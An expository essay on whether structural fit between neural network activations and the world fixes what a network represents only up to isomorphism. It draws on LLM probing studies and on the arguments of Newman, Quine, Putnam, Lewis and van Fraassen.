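# Whether structural fit determines what a neural network represents only up to isomorphism

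## Structural representation and the meaning of "up to isomorphism"

A structural representation represents something by sharing its pattern of relations. On a street map, for example, marks that are close together stand for places that are close together. Philosophers have long used this idea to explain how states of a mind or brain could be about anything. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now use it too, often without naming it. When they report that a language model represents geography, time or colour, their evidence is usually that relations among the model's internal states mirror relations among places, dates or colours.

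However, if a network's internal states match the structure of one domain, they match every other domain with the same structure equally well. In that sense, a structural match settles what the network represents "only up to isomorphism". Philosophers disagree about whether this is a serious limit or a technicality. The disagreement matters in practice because people who inspect AI systems want to use a model's internal states to learn what goal it has, as well as what map it contains.

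### The basic terms

A structure is a set of items together with specified relations among them. Four cities and the distances between them form one structure, and the same cities with the relation "has a direct rail link to" form another. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the structure of some things without specifying which relations count.

The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing. In a neural network it is typically an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces in response to an input. The target is the thing or domain that a vehicle, or a set of vehicles, is about. Content is how the vehicle represents its target, and it can be inaccurate. If a language model's vector for "Lima" represents the city as north of the equator, the target is still Lima, but the content is wrong.

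An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of the items of two structures in which items stand in a specified relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation. A homomorphism only has to map related items to related items. It may map several items to the same partner, and items that are not related may have partners that are. For example, assigning each year to its decade preserves the relation "no later than" but loses the order of the years within a decade. An automorphism is an isomorphism of a structure onto itself. For example, rotating a rectangle by 180 degrees moves each corner to where another corner was and preserves all the distances between corners.

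A structural representation is a set of vehicles that represents a domain at least partly because relations among the vehicles mirror relations in the domain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the two relations need not be of the same sort. Closeness between vectors may correspond to closeness in kilometres, years or hue. The idea could not be applied to networks without this freedom, but the freedom also creates a difficulty. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, defends a theory on which representation requires only a homomorphism to some external system, and she calls the resulting difficulty the uniqueness problem: a set of mental states will always map onto more than one external system.

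### Activation spaces, probes and similarity analysis

A layer with *n* units produces *n* numbers at a time. These numbers form an activation vector and give the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the activation space. Distances and directions between such points are relations among vehicles, and researchers can compare them with relations in the world.

One way to compare them is with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and saved the activation vector at the last token (word or word fragment) of each name. They then looked for a table of weights *W* that turns vectors into latitudes and longitudes with the least error, by minimising

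‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where the rows of *A* are the activation vectors, the rows of *Y* are the true coordinates, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. They scored the probe on names outside its training set by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0.

For the largest model, the score was 0.911 on places around the world and 0.864 on places in the United States, but only 0.359 on places within New York City. The same method scored 0.835 on the death years of 37,539 historical figures. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher (0.926 on world places), which is why Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations of space and time linear.

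Gurnee and Tegmark also saw how such a score could mislead. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in. A probe could still learn the latitude and longitude of each country and place every town at its country's centre, so the map would come from the probe's training rather than from the activations. To test for this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. On an error measure where chance is 0.5, the largest model's error averaged 0.164 on the omitted countries, against 0.071 when those countries were included in training. The predicted places tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the probe finds real structure in the activations but memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones. The probe learns that conversion from a pairing of vectors with places. The researchers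 supply the pairing, since they know which vector came from the word "Paris", and the probe's score measures how well it works.

Similarity analysis compares relations directly, without the fitted conversion. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took 18 common English colour terms and three models trained on text alone, among them BERT. For every pair of terms, they computed how similar the two activation vectors are, and how similar the two colours are in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose distances approximate the differences people see. They measured how closely the two rankings of pairs match using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer, with the colour terms placed in controlled sentences, reached a modest 0.24, which means that roughly 62 comparisons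 in every 100 agree and 38 disagree. But when they shuffled the colours, so that "violet" might be paired with the colour of olive, the correlation was no longer significant in any set-up, so the original pairing fits better than a random one. They add that complete isomorphism is rather unlikely, since people do more with colour words than name colours, and talk of isomorphism in real networks is always something of an idealisation.

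Newer work has made the probing results harder to interpret. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis of places and death years with static word vectors in place of a language model's activations. These vectors are fixed summaries of which words each word tends to appear near, and averaging them over the words in a name involves no network computation. The static vectors recovered place coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and death years with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 does much better, but most of its advantage lies in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Predicting coordinates from the correct country alone gives an R² of 0.96 or more, and within countries the ordering that probes recover from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 correlates only weakly with true latitude (0.35) and longitude (0.23). With whole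 continents left out, every set of vectors he tried did worse than guessing the average position.

Barenholtz claims that successful decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of geography from a record of how people write about places. He does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. He tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters, and his baseline does not apply to experiments that alter a model's activations and observe its behaviour. Some results exceed their baselines by more. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe for the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections scored 0.988 on a trained model, though it still scored about 0.5 on a model of the same design with random weights.

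### Four cities and four vectors

A small example shows what a structural match can determine. Four cities, A (south-west), B (south-east), C (north-east) and D (north-west), stand at the corners of a rectangle that measures 4 units from west to east and 3 from south to north. Its diagonals are 5. A network has four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the distances between them exactly match those between the cities. The distance between *a* and *b* is 4, the distance between *b* and *c* is 3, and so on.

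There are 24 ways to pair four vectors with four cities, and most of them don't preserve the distances. For example, if *a* is paired with B, *b* with A, *c* with C and *d* with D, then *a* and *d*, which are 3 apart, are paired with cities that are 5 apart. Once *a* is paired with a city, the distances determine the other pairings. The vector *c* is 5 from *a*, so it must go to the opposite corner. The vector *b* is 4 from *a*, so it must go to the other end of the long side, and *d* must go to the remaining city. Since *a* can be paired with any of the four cities, four pairings preserve the distances.

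| Pairing | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | A | B | C | D |
| East and west exchanged | B | A | D | C |
| North and south exchanged | D | C | B | A |
| Half-turn | C | D | A | B |

These are the four automorphisms of the rectangle. A shuffling test like the one on colours would show that they fit better than the other 20, but it could not distinguish between the four.

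If we move city C two units further east and move vector *c* to match, the six distances all differ: 3 (A to D), about 3.6 (B to C), 4 (A to B), 5 (B to D), 6 (C to D) and about 6.7 (A to C). Only A belongs both to the pair that is 3 apart and to the pair that is 4 apart, so *a* has to go to A. Similar reasoning fixes the rest, so only one pairing of vectors with cities preserves the distances. An irregular target can therefore allow only one structure-preserving pairing, provided that distance is the relation that counts.

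Without that proviso, the result no longer holds. In the rectangle example, the pairing that swapped *a* and *b* failed, but we can make it fit by replacing distance among the cities with lists of pairs. We put B–D and A–C on one list, because the vectors now paired with them are 3 apart, and let being on that list be the relation among cities that corresponds to "3 apart" among vectors. We then make similar lists for 4 and 5. The pairing now preserves every relation, because we built the lists to make it do so. A relation obtained by carrying an old one along a one-to-one mapping in this way is called a pushed-forward relation. If any set of pairs may count as a relation, all 24 pairings fit, for both the rectangle and the irregular figure.

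Some natural relations are nearly as permissive as contrived ones. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to group mentions of the same person or thing close together in activation space, and discusses the finding as an isomorphism between model representations and the structure of real-world knowledge. The relation it measures has only two values, same entity or different entity. Swapping Barack Obama's cluster with Joe Biden's would preserve every fact of that form, so this relation alone gives no reason to prefer one assignment of clusters to people over another.

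### Three kinds of alternative target

In the example, a structural match can fail to determine its target in three distinct ways, which people often conflate when they argue about isomorphism.

The mildest case is the same domain relabelled by an automorphism. The vectors are about these four cities and their distances. Only the matching of vectors to cities is left open, and there are four possible matchings. "Only up to isomorphism" here means "up to a reflection or a half-turn". Most real sets of cities resemble the irregular figure and have no such relabelling, but the plane they lie in still does, since a map and its mirror image contain the same distances. If the sign of every longitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's data is reversed, the best weights for longitude reverse sign too, and R² is unchanged. Something similar holds for the text that models learn from. *Symmetry in language statistics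 shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle that models form for the months, and the maps they form for places, from the assumption that how often two such words occur together depends only on how far apart the months or places are in time or space. As Karkada and colleagues note, shifting, rotating or reflecting the coordinates then leaves the statistics unchanged.

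A different domain may also have ordinary relations of the same form. For example, four colour samples could share a value on the blue–yellow axis of CIELAB and combine two levels of lightness, 30 units apart, with two positions on the red–green axis, 40 units apart. Samples that differ in both respects are then 50 units apart. Divided by ten, these distances are 3, 4 and 5, the same as those of the rectangle, and the relation is perceived difference, which was not invented for the purpose. The four vectors therefore fit the samples exactly as well as they fit the cities. Here, "only up to isomorphism" means that the form of the relations is known but the subject matter is not. Most sets of four things do not qualify as rivals of this kind, because the relations people ordinarily recognise among them do not give distances of 3, 4 and 5 in the right arrangement.

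Such rivals are a real concern in the study of language models. Williams observes that a model may depend on its match with the statistics of colour words, which partly mirror the relations among colours, so its match with colour space could be a side effect. Barenholtz's static vectors are evidence that the same worry applies to places and dates. Cities and text about cities are different targets, and the pattern in the activations could represent either.

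If we allow pushed-forward relations, the vectors are isomorphic to any domain of the right size. If we pair the four vectors with the members of a string quartet and define two players as "3 apart" when their vectors are, the match is perfect, as it would be for any four objects. Under this reading, "only up to isomorphism" means "up to number", and saying that the vectors share a structure with their target tells us only how many members the target has. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's account of our knowledge of the physical world, and the permutation argument proves it in general.

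## The permutation argument

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, but not its intrinsic qualities. He thought, for example, that when we hear notes of different pitch, we may infer that their causes also form a series, ordered by some characteristic that corresponds to pitch. But we cannot know what that characteristic is like in itself. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared this structural knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. He found Russell's idea attractive, but argued that it leaves us knowing almost nothing about the world.

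The problem is the phrase "some characteristic". Newman describes a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs have never met. We can map this society by drawing four dots on a circle and joining neighbours, so acquaintance gives it a cyclical structure. But in Russell's own logic a relation is a set of pairs (or triples, and so on), so we can give any four things the same structure by listing suitable pairs, as we did with the string quartet. If all we know about an unseen collection is that some relation gives it this structure, we know only that it has four members.

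The same reasoning applies to a collection of any size. If all we know about the physical world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, we know at most how many things it contains. Russell had a particular relation in mind, and Newman takes it to be the one Russell called causal continuity. But on Russell's principles that name can only be short for "whatever relation gives the world this structure". If he knew anything more about the relation, he would know something non-structural about the world.

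Newman argues that Russell's defender cannot escape the problem by excluding "fictitious" relations, which consist of nothing but a list, and considering only "real" ones. Suppose we already know one structure of four events, and use their places in it to name them a, α, β and γ. The list a–α, a–β, a–γ is fictitious. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly the same events, and it is more than a list. The defender must then exclude this relation as trivial and keep only important ones. Newman replies that we have no basis for comparing the importance of the rival relations, since all we know about them is which events they connect. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which he considers absurd.

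This last step depends on the assumption that we know nothing else about the relations. Newman accepts that a statement about structure can be informative when it concerns "a given, definite, relation". He suggests that Russell could rescue his theory by admitting direct knowledge of one relation between unperceived events, causal proximity, but then we would know more than structure. According to Kulic's *Reference and Reinterpretation* (2007), Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual reading of that letter, dated 24 April 1928, and argues that a crucial "not" is missing from its text.

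### Quine's proxy functions

Newman kept the collection of things fixed and varied the relations among them. The philosopher W. V. Quine used the same freedom to vary what words refer to. His essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968) begins with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language exclaim "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or brief stages in rabbits' lives. Pointing cannot settle which, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others.

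Proxy functions extend the problem from one word to an entire language. A proxy function is a one-to-one mapping that replaces each object with another throughout an interpretation. If a predicate was true of certain objects, we reinterpret it as true of their proxies instead. One of Quine's examples replaces every physical object with its cosmic complement, which is everything in the universe outside that object. "Harry" then refers to the universe minus Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that is the universe minus a tall thing, so "Harry is tall" has the same truth value as before.

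Reynolds (1994) works through a smaller case in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. Let *f* send London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. "London" now refers to Everest, and "is foggy" is true of an object when the thing that *f* sends to it is foggy. Under this scheme, "London is foggy" is about Everest, but it is true exactly when London is foggy.

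Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable, meaning that no possible evidence could favour one of these schemes over another. He thought the evidence for a translation consists of the sensory stimulations that prompt people to accept or reject sentences, and the logical connections between those sentences. He held that a proxy function leaves both unchanged, but Reynolds argues that it does not. If Everest were London's proxy and we discovered that Everest had never existed, we would still accept "London is foggy" when London was plainly foggy. We would not accept "the proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy", because we would think that London had no proxy. We can also infer the existence of more things from the longer sentence than from the original.

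This is a good objection to Quine's claim about evidence. It does not affect the mathematical claim, since Reynolds agrees that the two sentences have the same truth value. If we judge only by truth values, the proxy scheme does as well as the ordinary one.

### Putnam's cats and cherries

The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised an example to show that knowing under which circumstances a sentence would be true, and not just whether it is actually true, does not restrict what its words refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by letting the referents of "cat" and "mat" depend on how things are, while "on" keeps its ordinary meaning.

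| Circumstances | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | True on both interpretations |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | True on both interpretations |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | False on both interpretations |

In the last row, the reinterpreted sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark. The three rows cover every possibility, so the two interpretations make the sentence true in exactly the same circumstances. In the actual world there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, so the first row applies and "cat" refers to cherries under the reinterpretation.

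The definitions look contrived because they are tailored to one sentence and leave the meaning of "on" unchanged. Putnam's general result uses a simpler recipe. For each possible world, we choose a one-to-one mapping of its objects onto themselves and reinterpret every name and predicate in that world along the mapping. Every sentence of the language then keeps its truth value in every world. To prove this, we only need to show that the recipe works within a single world.

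### The proof

Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates the idea with a theory of three sentences: "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat". Suppose we reinterpret the theory so that "Ajax" refers to Betty, "Betty" refers to Chad, "Chad" refers to Ajax, and "is a cat" is true only of Betty and Chad. All three sentences are still true. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, counting the original arrangement, so this theory has at least six true interpretations over the same objects.

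To prove the result in general, we take a language with names, predicates, variables, an identity sign, "not", "and" and "there is an *x* such that". We can define "or", "if" and "every" from these. An interpretation *I* has a domain *D*, the collection of things under discussion. It assigns each name *a* a referent *I*(*a*) in *D*. It also assigns each predicate *P* an extension *I*(*P*), which is the set of things *P* is true of, or the set of pairs or longer sequences if *P* expresses a relation.

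Let *f* be a one-to-one mapping from *D* onto a domain *D*′, which may be *D* itself. "Onto" means that everything in *D*′ is the image of something in *D*. We define a new interpretation *J* over *D*′ by

*J*(*a*) = *f*(*I*(*a*))

*J*(*P*) = the set of all (*f*(*d*₁), …, *f*(*d*ₙ)) such that (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) is in *I*(*P*).

The extensions *J*(*P*) are pushed-forward relations. Expressions such as "*x* is a cat" have no truth value until *x* has a value, so the proof has to keep track of values as well. Let *s* give each variable a value in *D*, and let *fs* give each variable the image of that value. The claim is that, for every formula φ and every choice of *s*,

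φ is true in *I* under *s* if and only if φ is true in *J* under *fs*.

The proof is by induction on the length of φ. We show that the claim holds for the shortest formulas, and then that it still holds whenever we build a longer formula from shorter ones.

**Predicates.** Suppose φ applies *P* to terms (names or variables) whose values in *I* are *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ. Their values in *J* are *f*(*d*₁), …, *f*(*d*ₙ). If (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) is in *I*(*P*), then (*f*(*d*₁), …, *f*(*d*ₙ)) is in *J*(*P*) by definition. Conversely, if (*f*(*d*₁), …, *f*(*d*ₙ)) is in *J*(*P*), it is the image of some sequence in *I*(*P*). That sequence must be (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), because *f* never sends two things to the same image.

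**Identity.** For the same reason, *f*(*d*₁) = *f*(*d*₂) exactly when *d*₁ = *d*₂.

The truth values of φ and ψ determine those of "not φ" and "φ and ψ", so if φ and ψ keep their truth values, the longer formulas do too.

**"There is".** "There is an *x* such that φ" is true in *I* when φ is true in *I* for some value *d* of *x*. By the claim for φ, this happens exactly when φ is true in *J* with *f*(*d*) as the value of *x*. Everything in *D*′ is *f*(*d*) for some *d*, so the longer formula has the same truth value in *I* and *J*.

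A complete sentence has no variables waiting for a value, so *s* drops out, and every sentence has the same truth value in *I* and *J*. ∎

When *D*′ is *D*, the two interpretations coincide only if *f* leaves the referent of every name and the extension of every predicate unchanged, which makes *f* an automorphism of the original interpretation. Any other permutation gives a different assignment of referents. A more expressive language does not rule out the second interpretation. If we add "there is a set such that", *f* maps each subset of *D* to a subset of *D*′, and the last step of the proof works as before.

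Button traces arguments of this kind to Gottlob Frege in 1893 and counts Newman's among them. Putnam does not cite Newman, and Kulic reports that Putnam claimed to have arrived at his argument independently.

### The model-theoretic version

The permutation argument starts from a true interpretation. Putnam (1977) does not assume one in *Realism and Reason*, an address published four years before his cats and cherries example. He supposes that we have an ideal theory that is consistent, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple and elegant as we like. A metaphysical realist, as Putnam uses the term, believes that even this theory might be false, because truth depends on a world that is independent of our ways of describing it.

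Putnam assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that the ideal theory implies this. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, a consistent theory has a model, which is an interpretation that makes all of its sentences true. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a theory in an ordinary (countable) language has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size. So the ideal theory has a model with exactly as many members as the world. We can map those members one-to-one onto the things in the world and use the mapping to carry the model's relations over to those things. By the theorem just proved, the ideal theory is true of the world itself under the resulting interpretation.

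The interpretation also agrees with observation. If the theory includes the sentence "there is a cow in front of me", that sentence comes out true whenever it seems to be true. Putnam therefore asks what could make this interpretation the wrong one. The usual replies add a constraint on reference, such as a causal connection, but he regards the constraint as more theory that needs interpreting. Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that our words have no definite reference and, as Button emphasises, he meant that absurdity to count against metaphysical realism.

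The model-theoretic argument proves more than the permutation theorem, because it shows that a theory that is false on its intended interpretation can still be true on another. The only restriction is that the world must be the right size. A theory which implies that there are exactly three things cannot be true of a world with four, however we interpret its predicates. For infinite worlds, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem removes this restriction by guaranteeing a model of whatever infinite size we need.

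Size can matter again, however, once we hold the reference of a single word fixed. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, imagines a language whose only descriptive word is "water". A theory in this language implies, for every number *N*, that at least *N* things are water and at least *N* are not. If there are only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false on every interpretation in which "water" refers to water, even if the world is infinite. Putnam's argument avoids this result only if the reference of "water" is open too.

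Van Fraassen also notes that the theorems guarantee only that suitable mappings exist, not that we can identify one. To identify one, we must describe the things it maps our words to. But if we can describe cats, we can see that an interpretation on which our word "cat" refers to cherries is wrong. Van Fraassen concludes that Putnam's argument presents no paradox for a language we already speak. He grants that this reply does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language.

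Researchers who have only a network's activations are in much the same position as the anthropologists. They understand the words "Paris" and "latitude", but not yet the activation vectors. If they know which relation among cities they want to compare with the distances between vectors, they can answer Newman's charge that the comparison is empty, but this doesn't show that the vectors are about that relation.

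### From sentences to activation vectors

To apply the argument to a network, we hold its weights, activations and outputs fixed and vary only the targets. Let *r* assign a target to each vehicle, and suppose that a relation *R* among the vehicles mirrors a relation *S* among the targets. Now apply any one-to-one mapping *f* to the targets, and let *S*′ be the pushed-forward version of *S*. For any two vehicles *v* and *w*,

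*R*(*v*, *w*) if and only if *S*(*r*(*v*), *r*(*w*)) if and only if *S*′(*f*(*r*(*v*)), *f*(*r*(*w*))).

The new targets match the vehicles exactly as well as the old ones. This argument uses only the step of the proof that deals with predicates, so the vectors need not be sentences or have any grammar. Johnson similarly extends arguments about language to the mind, and treats Quine's arguments about translation as a version of her uniqueness problem.

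The argument works even if the match is imperfect. We can pair each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a different whole number and define the number's "latitude" and "longitude" as those of its place. The table of coordinates *Y* keeps the same entries, so the best weights *W* and the probe's score are also the same. Leaving out the numbers paired with each country's places, one country at a time, gives the same errors as leaving out the places themselves.

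Abdou and colleagues' shuffling test on colours does not exclude such rivals, because it kept the distances between colours fixed. If we shuffle the distances along with the colours, the correlation does not change. A shuffling test can therefore count against a different pairing under the same relation, but not against one whose relation has been pushed forward to match the new pairing.

The new assignment also preserves the network's mistakes. If a vector wrongly places Lima north of the equator, then under the new assignment it wrongly gives Lima's number a positive "latitude". An assignment that explains a network's errors therefore has an alternative with the same pattern of errors, just as a reinterpreted theory has the same false sentences as the original.

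Newman's objection also applies to networks. Suppose a network with random weights produces a different vector for each of a thousand place names. We can define a relation among the places that perfectly mirrors the distances between those vectors. If every relation counts, training does not improve the match between a network and the world. Anyone who thinks that training gives a network a map of the world must therefore rely on something besides the existence of a matching relation.

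Other parts of the argument are harder to apply to networks. The permutation theorem compares the truth values of sentences, but an activation vector has no truth value until we decide what it represents and how. There is also no accepted way to divide activations into names, predicates and quantifiers, which the induction would require. We don't need a theorem to show that reassigning targets leaves the network's computation unchanged, because activations depend on the weights and the input, and neither includes our choice of target. The computation alone therefore does not determine the target, though the computation together with the network's surroundings might.

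Putnam's model-theoretic argument has no direct counterpart for networks, because it requires a logically consistent set of sentences, and a network is not a set of sentences. We therefore cannot infer that an ideal network, one that performed every task perfectly, must represent the world accurately. The theorem does apply to the sentences a language model produces, and we could reinterpret the words in its answers just as Quine reinterprets ours. But those words were in use before the model existed, and if we let them keep their ordinary meanings, we are already relying on facts from outside the network.

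The largest difference is that a network has causal relations, whereas a formal theory is only a set of symbols. Some of these relations are internal, since activations cause later activations, which in turn cause outputs. Permuting the targets doesn't change these internal relations, and we can push them forward like any other relation among vehicles. They add to the structure that a target has to match, but they don't favour the original targets over their proxies.

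Causal relations between the network and the world are different, because they connect vehicles to particular things. The vector for "Lima" occurs when the word "Lima" appears in the input, and the word appears in the training text partly because people have lived in Lima and written about it. The number paired with Lima in our example had no part in that history. If we reassign the vector to the number, its causal connection is still to the city. We could define a pushed-forward relation that connects the vector to the number in the same pattern, but that relation would not be causation. Putnam was not persuaded by this kind of reply, because he thought it was as puzzling how the word "causes" comes to refer to one relation rather than another as how "cat" comes to refer to cats.

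## Whether added constraints are "just more theory"

Suppose a realist tells Putnam that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that this answer is just another sentence we can add to our theory of the world. The enlarged theory is still consistent, so many interpretations still make it true, and on some of them "cause" does not refer to causation. The same reply works against any constraint put into words. Philosophers call this reply the just-more-theory manoeuvre.

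Under Reynolds's mapping, "London" refers to Everest, and "causes" applies to the proxies of two things whenever the first thing causes the second. The sentence "London causes our uses of 'London'" stays true because London does cause our uses of its name and the mapping leaves those uses unchanged, so the reinterpreted "causes" applies to Everest and those uses. The sentence "a name refers to whatever causes our uses of it" also stays true, if it was true before and we reinterpret "refers to" in the same way. The proof of the permutation theorem covers any number of such sentences.

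### Lewis's answer

David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts this result about sentences but denies that it leaves reference open. To work out what view of reference Putnam's argument requires, he starts with local descriptivism, much of which he thinks is right. Suppose a detective gives the name "Jack the Ripper" to whoever committed certain murders. The detective's other words already have referents, so the name refers to the person who best fits the detective's theory. Several names can also acquire referents together, as they would if the detective suspected a couple and described how the two were related. If two candidates fit equally well, the name is indeterminate between them, and Lewis accepts this modest indeterminacy.

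Local descriptivism explains how new terms get their referents only when other terms already have theirs. What Lewis calls global descriptivism applies the method to our whole vocabulary at once, so that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory true. No words then have fixed referents that could constrain what the others refer to. Putnam's conclusion follows that a consistent theory can hardly fail to be true, provided the world contains enough things. Lewis points out that the theory does not have to be ideal, because the proof never uses that assumption.

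Lewis finds the conclusion so plainly false that he rejects global descriptivism. Something besides the truth of our theory must constrain reference. Let *C* be this constraint, and let *C*-theory be our statement of it. Putnam assumes that we impose *C* by accepting *C*-theory. Lewis answers that an acceptable interpretation must conform to *C* itself, not merely make *C*-theory true.

The two requirements give different results in the London example. The reinterpretation makes the causal sentences true, but it pairs the name "London" with Everest, and Everest doesn't cause people to use that name. If causation constrains reference, this interpretation is wrong, whether or not anyone has stated a causal theory of reference. Similarly, a limiter on a lorry's engine restricts its speed whatever the notice in the cab means.

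Lewis considers two reasons why people might doubt the distinction, one of which comes from the rules of debate. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent names a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words of that answer got their reference. Repeating the answer begs the question, and a new answer invites the same challenge. The respondent cannot win the debate, but the answer may still be correct, and its words may have their reference because of the constraint they describe. Lewis takes this diagnosis from the philosopher Michael Devitt.

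The other, deeper reason is that language depends on human convention, so it is natural to think that if a theory of reference is true, we made it true by deciding to use words that way. Lewis quotes Putnam's remark that "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were right, every constraint would be more theory, because the decision that established it would be something we say or think, and would itself need interpreting. Lewis rejects this picture and takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to, or even how reference is settled.

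Lewis uses the same point against an exception in Putnam's argument. Putnam allows that realists could escape the argument by claiming a supernatural power to grasp objects directly, though he thinks such a claim is scientifically disreputable. Lewis asks why a sixth sense should connect us with the cat Nana any better than seeing or holding her. Perhaps Putnam exempts supernatural constraints because they would not depend on our stipulating them. But then a natural constraint that does not depend on stipulation should be exempt too.

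Lewis's argument allows for a further constraint but does not identify it. His own candidate was naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity in the world, rather than causation. He thought that causal relations usually matter because they figure in the descriptions that speakers attach to words, such as "the trees that lie behind my uses of 'beech'", and those descriptions are more theory. David Chalmers sees little reason to accept versions of the naturalness proposal on which the world fixes content largely independently of the thinker. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, doubts that naturalness was Lewis's main theory, because nearly everywhere else Lewis held that conventions of use determine what a language means. The distinction between satisfying *C*-theory and conforming to *C* holds for any of these constraints.

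### Who begs the question

According to *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism* (Lampronti, 2024), Putnam thinks that realists beg the question when they appeal to causation, and realists reply that he distorts their view and begs the question himself. The realists are right on the narrow point that Putnam begs the question. He wants to derive an absurdity from realism, so he may use only premises that a realist accepts, and a causal theorist does not accept that reference depends on which sentences we hold true.

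To revive the argument, Putnam's defenders have to show that the difficulty arises within realism itself. Button tries to do this by arguing that a realist who takes seriously the possibility that even an ideal theory is radically false must also take seriously the possibility that our words have no definite meaning, which is incoherent.

We can fill in the step as follows. If the causal theory of reference is an empirical theory, it is part of the ideal theory. The realist says that the ideal theory might be radically false, so the causal theory might be false too. She then cannot assume it when she explains how her doubts are about anything. If she exempts the causal theory from doubt, she has to say why it is more secure than the rest of science. Lampronti presents the result as a dilemma in which a causal theory is either empirical, and so more theory, or magical.

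Button also discusses magic. He borrows William James's idea that metaphysicians are satisfied once they have a "solving name" for their problem, and he lists "Causal" and "Natural" among the modern examples. He reports that he set out to show that metaphysics belongs to magic, but succeeded only in part.

The dilemma is weakest in its claim that an empirical constraint must be mere theory. Our account of digestion is empirical and could be wrong, but digestion does not depend on it. A realist can say the same about reference. She may be unsure whether the causal theory is true and still hold that, if it is, causation gives her words their content, including the words she uses to express her doubts. Button's argument challenges people who combine this view with unlimited doubt about ideal science. Researchers can ask what a vector represents without accepting such doubt.

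Van Fraassen rejects the assumption, shared by Lewis and Putnam's realist opponents, that something has to fix the reference of our own language. He calls "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English might have developed differently, but nobody who counts "cat" as a word of her own language can coherently deny it. If we worry that "green" has the wrong extension, we must be worrying that some green things are not in the extension of "green", or that some other things are. Van Fraassen thinks this worry makes no sense, so he sees no need for causation or naturalness to fix reference. He adds that if local descriptivism explained how each stage of a language grew out of the one before, it would leave no further question about the language as a whole.

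This reassurance still does not extend to his anthropologists, or to researchers studying a network's activations. A Dutch speaker who asks in Dutch whether the English word "cat" is a word for cats has to investigate how English speakers use it, even though an English speaker asked the same question in English can only say yes.

### Why reference and not a rival relation

Lewis's answer presupposes that reference is the relation we should care about. In a draft of January 2026, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that Lewis still needs a reason to prefer reference over rival relations, such as one he calls "greference". He argues that only primitive normativity provides that reason. Normative facts concern what we ought to do or think. In *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025), Dasgupta calls normativity primitive when it is neither identical to nor reducible to natural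 facts, or even supernatural facts about God.

The London example gives us a rival to reference. A word "proxy-refers" to the proxy of whatever it refers to, so "London" proxy-refers to Everest. Proxy-reference violates the causal constraint on reference, but it satisfies a parallel constraint, that a name proxy-refers to the proxy of whatever causes our uses of it. Insisting that our question was about reference doesn't rule out proxy-reference, because the mapping carries reference to proxy-reference, and so the word "refers" refers to the first and proxy-refers to the second. In *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism*, Price (1998) raises a related problem about circularity, asking whether philosophers who define a term by describing the role of the thing it refers to can treat the word "reference" in the same way.

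Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, replies to an earlier version of the challenge, from 2018, which was to explain why it is objectively better to describe the world in natural terms than in "shmatural" ones, their gerrymandered substitutes. Sider illustrates the challenge with a parallel puzzle about "shmeference", a relation that connects words to shmatural properties.

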